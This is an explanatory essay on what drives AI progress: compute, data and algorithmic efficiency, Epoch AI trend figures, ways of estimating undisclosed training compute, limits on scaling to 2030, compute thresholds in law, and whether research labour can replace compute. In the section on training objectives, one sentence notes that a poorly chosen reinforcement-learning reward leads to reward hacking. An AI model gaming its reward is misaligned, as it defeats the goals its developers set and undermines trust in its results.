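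Other evidence on the size of the data effect is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the makers of the best new dataset claimed a 10-fold gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold for cheaper hardware, 5-fold for better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold for more efficient use of the hardware and 8-fold for better data. These factors were chosen to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, so they show only that better data could account for a large part of the saving.

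Beren Millidge had already argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and Ho of Epoch AI considers his argument the best case for that view. Millidge relied mainly on experience in the field. He pointed out that Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup, and that leading laboratories pay enormous sums to data companies, one of which, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. He also proposed training an old and a new architecture on an old and a new dataset with the same compute. Patel and Han ran essentially that experiment, and at their scale the result matched his prediction.

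Millidge's claim, however, is broader than what Patel and Han tested. He had in mind text written by paid experts, synthetic text aimed at particular skills, and environments for reinforcement learning, none of which they examined as a source of improvement. If these matter as much as he thinks, the experiment understates the role of data at leading laboratories, even if it overstates the value of filtering there. He also accepted that "high quality" often means close to the benchmarks. He doesn't count this against his argument, because he thinks the resemblance between newer data and the tests is a large part of how models have improved. But it makes the gain less useful to someone whose tasks look nothing like the tests.

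Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Choosing better pages from the same archive must eventually bring smaller gains. After that, any further compute savings from data would have to come from text that people or models have not yet written.

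## The figures forecasters track

Effective compute grows because methods and data improve and developers buy more chips. The chips are easier for outsiders to measure, because company accounts, building permits and satellite images provide evidence of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, brings together the main series. The table adds the capacity of the largest data centre, which Epoch AI tracks separately, and the length of training runs.

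| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
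| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years |

If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. The growth of chip sales is harder to reconcile with the growth of training runs.

### Chips and power

The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, which counts each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the site. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If that is the largest site by then, the record capacity will have taken about 11 months to double instead of seven.

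Sales of new computing power grew about 6-fold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

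The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar is an average of uneven gains. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Counting chips in H100-equivalents also leaves out some of the improvements in newer chips. By Epoch AI's measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

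The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that all the AI chips sold so far would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its own power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years, its power capacity grew 9.5-fold and its computing power about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

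Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The five median estimates add up to 6.1 million, just under 40% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide.

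### Estimating compute that developers do not publish

Most leading developers no longer publish their models' size or training data, so the 6ND formula is often unusable. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes what analysts do instead. One method is to work from chip time and utilisation, as in the earlier examples. OpenAI wrote that its largest ImageGPT model took roughly 2,500 days on a V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, that gives

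2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Training compute can be estimated from cost instead of chip time. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100 hours, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this model, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

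When even the price is unknown, analysts estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. They take the median of these estimates across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this by hiding the true figures for some models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

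Estimating training compute from benchmark scores fails for newer models in particular. A curve fitted to older, less efficient models overestimates the compute used to train newer ones. Part of a reasoning model's score also comes from the compute it uses while answering, not from training. Researchers can't use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are derived from scores.

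Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it might be off by a factor of 3, "likely" if by a factor of 10 and "speculative" if by a factor of about 31. Errors of this size matter much less for a long trend than for a recent change. If the starting figure is right and the final one is three times too high, growth measured as 5-fold a year over six years was really 4.2-fold a year. With the same error, growth measured as 5-fold over a single year was really 1.7-fold. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year for the trend since 2020. Whether growth has slowed since 2025 is much less certain, because there is little data on closed models after early that year.

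Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest public estimate of training compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There seems to be no comparable estimate for a closed model released in 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's head and OpenAI's president said GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but neither said for how long. If each chip has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format and runs at 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. One month would give 2.6 × 10²⁶ and six months in the faster 8-bit format would give over 3 × 10²⁷, so the chip count alone leaves a twelvefold range.

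A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each used about 10²⁷ FLOP. He reasoned that a developer could spare 200,000 H100s for three months and train in 8-bit format. Other commenters disputed the sizes he assumed for several models. If training compute had grown 5-fold a year since Grok 4, a run in April 2026 would have used about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. His guess is a little below that trend, but the difference is well within its uncertainty.

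### Experiments, final runs and use

Developers spend a small part of their research and development compute budget on the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai, and 22.6% for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

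The Chinese figures combine documents the two companies published when they went public with outside estimates of each model's compute. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher.

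Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. In 2025, research and development used roughly half of OpenAI's total compute, and serving users took the other half. If final training runs still used about a tenth of the research and development compute, they accounted for around 5% of the total.

Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses that Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion.

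### The largest run cannot outgrow the chips

Suppose the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the compute used by the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, and runs stay the same length. The largest run's share of the world's chips then doubles every year. Starting from 5%, it reaches 100% after about 4.3 years (log₂ 20). The table shows how other assumptions change this result.

| Assumption changed | Yearly growth in the run's share | Years from 5% to 100% |
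|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00-fold | 4.3 |
| World compute grows 3-fold, as it did in 2025 | 1.67-fold | 5.9 |
| The largest run grows 4-fold | 1.60-fold | 6.4 |
| Runs become 1.4 times as long each year | 1.43-fold | 8.4 |

The evidence suggests a share lower than 5%. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4's training compute would occupy about 160,000 H100s for three months, around 2% of the capacity that existed in early 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% after 5.6 years, around the end of 2030. Developers would hit a limit well before then, because they also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

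The share may not be doubling. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the 100,000 used to train Astra are equivalent to 250,000 H100s, about 1% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI said it used "more than" 100,000, and another developer may have trained a larger model privately. But the two runs with public evidence don't show a rising share.

Longer runs provide the most relief in the table, but they have a limit of their own. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start later and use better chips and methods. If these improve together at a rate g, a run of L years that ends on that date has an effective compute proportional to

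L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. With methods improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI reaches the same median, with an interval of 6 to 14 months, and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. If methods improved 10-fold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months.

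Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI suggests they might do so by speeding up construction or spreading a run over several sites.

Most of the other ways to relax the limit work only once. A developer could double the share of its chips that goes to the final run, or switch to a number format that doubles the chips' speed. Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the switch would appear as growth in training compute. When the share is doubling every year, each of these doublings delays the limit by a year.

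### From inputs to abilities

The simplest way to forecast capability is to extend the trend in past scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra leads with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. At 14 points a year, Astra's four-point lead over Sol equals about three and a half months of progress.

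Extending the line from Astra to the end of 2030 gives a score of about 226. The index ranks models but does not describe tasks, so it is hard to say what such a model could do. A single score also hides differences between subjects. Astra, for example, leads in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, without a comparable jump in the growth of training compute, so a forecaster who relied on compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

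Another approach is to estimate how much compute an ability needs and when developers will have it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does this for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It combines an estimate of the compute required with projections of investment, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Suppose the requirement were 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods used for Grok 4. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's compute, and with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, developers would reach it in 2.8 years. A requirement 100 times higher would add only 1.7 years. Nobody knows the actual requirement, but rapid growth makes such forecasts fairly insensitive to it. They are very sensitive to a slowdown, however. At 3-fold growth, the same hundredfold error would add over four years.

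Forecasters also use the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link it to compute with two equations:

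growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

growth in efficiency = r × growth in compute for experiments

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, so halving it turns a 4-fold yearly increase into a 2-fold one. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows at γ(1 + r) times that rate. Halving compute growth therefore halves the time horizon's growth, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

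Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI, so γ(1 + r) is about 0.9. This is consistent with OpenAI's compute and time horizons having grown at nearly the same rate.

They also tested whether γ stays constant as compute grows, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after correcting for models that were not compute-optimal. Despite these high percentages, the evidence is limited because it covers only two families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat among the largest models.

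The equations do not allow for faster progress through more or better researchers, whether human or AI. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. This use is an input to research, and increasing it may add little progress if experiments still have to wait for chips. But if agents start doing much of the research, a model that rules out such an effect is more likely to underestimate the pace of progress than to overestimate it.

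### Will the growth last until 2030?

*Trends in AI* says that growth in training compute, costs and power appears "set to continue through 2030". At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, renting H100s to train Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million. Five years of growth at the dashboard's rates would bring a single run to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP and about $365 billion by mid-2030. If final runs still used a tenth of research and development compute, the developer would be spending over $3 trillion on research.

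*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI's own newsletter, is more doubtful. It explains that the leading developers have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's total at the end of that year. If they keep quadrupling their compute while the total triples, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five.

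After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain 4-fold annual growth while chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the world would have to multiply its capital spending on AI by 2.7 each year. Spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present economic output. According to the newsletter, such growth is possible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

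Construction time may slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* sets out how long a developer has to wait for each scale of investment:

| Investment | What the developer must do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
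| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

If a developer waits to see the results of one investment before making another ten times larger, its investment can grow 10-fold a year when the wait is one year, but only 1.7-fold a year when the wait is four and a half years. Developers have been avoiding this limit by ordering capacity before they know whether they will need it, but they risk more money each time.

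Whitfill and colleagues fed OpenAI's spending projections into their model. These projections stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implies. They would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If γ also shrinks as compute grows, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results might suggest, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

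*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much beyond a month of work. It predicts that progress will speed up once AI systems automate much of AI research, but notes that compute limits might slow progress around 2030.

Toby Ord questions what additional compute would achieve. If reinforcement learning scales as poorly as he inferred from o1's scores, progress could slow even if compute keeps growing. The ECI has shown no such slowdown so far, but for part of that time developers were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, which they can do only once.

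In the year after Whitfill's forecast, spending grew faster than most of these arguments would imply. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps it pay for more chips. In a sign of financial strain, Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

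None of this tests the slowdown forecasts, which mostly concern 2027 and later. Growth in training compute will probably slow somewhat by 2030, since 5-fold growth would require either an economic transformation or using a rapidly growing share of the world's chips for one run. The timing is much less certain. Progress would continue after a slowdown, because even constant spending on chips adds to the stock for years and developers could keep improving their methods.

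### Compute thresholds in law

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and so places extra duties on its developer. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above that level. Another 22 might be above it, but the public evidence is too weak to tell. This uncertainty matters less to a regulator than to an outside analyst, because the developer knows how much compute it used and the law can require it to report the figure.

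A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. The first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Based on past trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP already costs about $14 million, which many companies can afford.

As training methods improve, a model as capable as those the 10²⁵ FLOP limit was meant to cover can fall below it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about eight months, and with 8 × 10²³ after three years. The limit also excludes the compute a reasoning model uses while answering, which can make the model much more capable.

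Lawmakers face a trade-off when they set a compute threshold for regulating models. Raising it keeps the number of regulated models manageable but exempts more of the capable ones, while lowering it covers efficient models along with many harmless ones. Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test.

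## The case for calling these the central inputs

Forecasts based on compute, data and efficiency assume that these drive AI progress. Many people repeat this assumption, but its best-known sources define the inputs differently and give different reasons for it.

### Where the claim comes from

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez named three factors behind the advance of AI: algorithmic innovation, data, and the compute available for training. They measured only compute, because the other two are hard to track. The compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image classifier that popularised deep learning in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

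A year later, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton made a broader argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress stalls, while computation keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. His essay is advice about which methods to develop, and it barely treats data as a separate input.

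The name "AI triad" comes from a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He summed up the field this way: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He said computer scientists had long used this three-part division. TIME later wrote for general readers that progress in compute, data and algorithms predictably drives progress in AI.

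Amodei, Hernandez and Buchanan all wrote about algorithms, a much wider category than optimisation. Buchanan's example of an algorithm is GPT-3 with its 175 billion learned parameters, so he includes the architecture and even the trained model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups algorithms with data quality and training techniques. Replacing "algorithms" with "optimisation" narrows the claim, so evidence for the triad does not automatically support the narrower version.

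### Three meanings of "central"

An input can be central in at least three senses:

- It determines what a particular trained model is like.
- It explains progress across the field.
- A company or government can measure and control it.

The optimiser is central in the first sense, since it turns the data into parameter values. But newer optimisers have contributed much less to the field's progress than improvements in architecture and data. The optimiser is also nearly useless as a means of control, because it is a short piece of code that anyone can copy.

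Compute, by contrast, does not determine a particular model, because the same amount can train a small model or a large one. But it is the easiest of the inputs to measure, which is why Amodei and Hernandez chose it and why it suits policymakers, Buchanan's intended readers. This can also make compute look more important than it is, since training compute is easy to plot over time and ideas have no unit of measurement.

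The case for centrality in all three senses rests on four premises:

1. Once a developer has fixed the architecture, the objective and the starting values, the data, the update rule and the number of updates determine the trained model, apart from randomness.
2. Within tested ranges, model size, data and compute predict the loss, while many design details matter little.
3. Past progress came largely from increasing these inputs and using them better.
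4. Developers can buy the inputs and increase them on purpose.

### What determines a trained model

Premise 1 is close to a definition of training. A training run is a calculation, and repeating it with the same inputs gives the same parameters, apart from chance effects such as rounding differences on parallel chips. Compute affects the parameters only indirectly, by limiting the model's size and the number of updates.

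The premise is secure partly because it takes a lot as given, including the objective. Suppose a model with one parameter has to predict a single number, and its training data are 0, 0 and 9. The best prediction is the mean, 3, if the penalty is the squared error, and the median, 0, if it is the absolute error. The data, the architecture and the starting value are the same in both cases, so the objective is a separate choice that can change the result.

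For pretraining, it is reasonable to leave the objective off the list. Nearly all language models learn to predict the next token, so the objective cannot explain why some are better than others. This reasoning does not apply to reinforcement learning, where developers choose different rewards and a poor choice leads to reward hacking. Amodei and Hernandez counted interactive environments, including their graders, as data. Classifying the reward as data keeps the list at three, but "data" then includes the developer's decision about what the model should do. It seems clearer to list the objective separately when explaining what a particular model is like.

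### What scaling laws hold fixed

Some of the best evidence for premise 2 is Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a transformer's shape has little effect on its loss, but that finding concerns a single architecture. Architecture can also change the return on compute, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows. The constants in a scaling law depend on the architecture, the tokeniser, the quality of the text and the optimiser, so its predictions hold only while the developer keeps these roughly the same.

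Defenders of the premise can answer that changes as important as the transformer are rare, and that the inputs predict loss well in the periods between such changes. They can add that much of the transformer's value comes from making large amounts of compute more useful. This fits Sutton's argument, because he recommends methods based on how well they use computation.

But if a method's value depends on compute, nobody can say how much of the progress each one caused. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple formulas, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

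capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

The first is the usual assumption behind effective compute. The second is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose A and T both start at 10 and rise to 100. Under the second formula, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. If the algorithms improve first, capability stays at 100 until compute grows, so compute appears to account for the whole gain. If compute grows first, capability rises to 1,000, and the better algorithms then multiply it by 10, so each appears to account for half the gain on a logarithmic scale. The shares depend on the order even though the final result is the same. Real algorithms presumably fall somewhere between the two formulas, and any division of past progress into percentages has some of this problem.

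### Where past progress came from

Sutton supports premise 3 with cases from four fields. In chess, programs based on massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go, where the winning programs also learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat methods that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

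Sutton credits Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to massive search on special hardware. Buchanan uses the same IBM machine to illustrate the older approach of encoding experts' knowledge, because it drew heavily on information from grandmasters. Both descriptions can be true, so Deep Blue is a poor test of whether computation or human knowledge matters more. Sutton also accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. His examples support building in less knowledge, but they do not show that designers can avoid building in any.

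Some of the most valuable ideas in AI took very little compute to demonstrate, so scale is not all that matters. Amodei and Hernandez list several, measuring compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The paper that introduced the transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The paper that introduced Adam used less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days.

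Microsoft AI's main pretraining phase in 2026 used about 800,000 times as much compute as the transformer paper. That compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would itself have remained a good translation model if nobody had scaled it up. Both were necessary, which supports a list that includes algorithms as well as compute. It gives less support to a list that names only optimisation instead of algorithms, because Adam contributed much less than the transformer.

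Recent progress is also hard to attribute to scale alone. Epoch AI reports that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. This is consistent with Premise 3, since better data and better training are ways of using the inputs better. But almost any advance could be described that way, so the premise can hardly be wrong when read this broadly.

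A narrower, testable claim is that growth in models and datasets explains more of the past improvement than better methods do. Ho's earlier statistical work supports this claim, as it attributed most of the improvement in language models up to 2023 to scale. That estimate is subject to the problems of its method and predates reasoning models, so it is reasonable evidence about the past decade but weak evidence about the past two years.

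### What money can buy

Developers have been able to buy compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Developers can also buy data, as the market in reinforcement-learning tasks shows. Better methods are harder to buy, because a company can pay for researchers and experiments but cannot be sure that they will find anything.

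One objection is that chips, energy, money and researchers are the real inputs, and that they produce compute, data and algorithms. Each of these four can run short. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI regards such speed as rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

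Staff are also a large input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a developer divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of spending also measures its contribution at the margin, so 1% more researchers would add about 0.33% to research output. On that assumption, a list of inputs that omits researchers leaves out a substantial contribution.

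Lohn and Musser, in *AI and Compute*, used limits of this kind to predict that compute could not keep growing as fast as it had in the 2010s. They were right, as growth slowed from a doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than 11-fold a year, to about 5-fold a year since 2020. But scaling continued, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier.

Money, energy and staff affect a model only through the compute, data and methods they provide. Someone predicting what a given training run will produce therefore needs to consider only those three. Power stations and chip factories may matter more to someone predicting how large runs will be in 2030, or trying to slow them down.

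### Can research labour replace compute?

The inputs also produce one another. Compute generates the attempts that serve as data in reinforcement learning and runs the experiments that lead to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips.

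If one input could replace the others, a shortage of any of them would matter little. Economists have studied this question mainly for research labour and compute, because AI systems may soon supply a vast amount of research labour while the number of chips grows slowly. They describe the relationship with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. A standard formula for research effort is

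effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what extra labour achieves, starting from an effort of 1, when the weights are equal and compute is fixed at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
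| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is above 1, labour can replace compute, and adding researchers increases research effort without limit. If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort, because they would be waiting for experiments to run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could support at close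 to the size of the largest models. As models grew, the cost of those experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies shifted their spending towards compute. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data cannot show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant in their data. It also puts training compute in both the quantity they try to explain and the variables they use to explain it, so a σ near zero may partly reflect how they built the dataset. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

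*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly how much compute a good choice of experiments can save. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Experienced human researchers worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a result that took the human 40 hours of chip time would take the model about 17.

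Better judgement can therefore replace some compute, at least in small experiments with quick feedback. But the 40-hour limit did not include the compute that the model used for its own thinking, so part of the saving came from using more compute elsewhere. The tasks also do not resemble the near-frontier experiments that produced Whitfill and Wu's low estimate. A researcher may need a lot of compute to find out whether a method works at 10²⁵ FLOP.

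Time is another limit. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. Trammell (2026) builds a theory of research on this kind of constraint in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling everything in a factory doubles its output, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are no better than one. If an improvement requires ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it will take ten weeks however many researchers and chips are available.

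Trammell argues that progress depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, extra researchers stay useful. If the tools improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, and in the worst case it settles at a higher but steady rate. Copies of one AI model should be easy to coordinate because they can share code and records instantly, but they also tend to share biases and so duplicate one another's ideas. Nobody has measured how these effects balance. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

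Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether better AI researchers could now keep progress accelerating without more training compute or human staff. In their model, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research output by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold gain in productivity from a recent model, which works out to 9% a point when spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is too high, though they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

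So far, research labour seems able to replace some compute but not to make up for a halt in compute growth. If σ is low for large experiments, compute is more central than the triad implies, because a shortage of it would also limit the search for better algorithms. If σ is high, skilled research labour, human or artificial, should be listed as a separate input.
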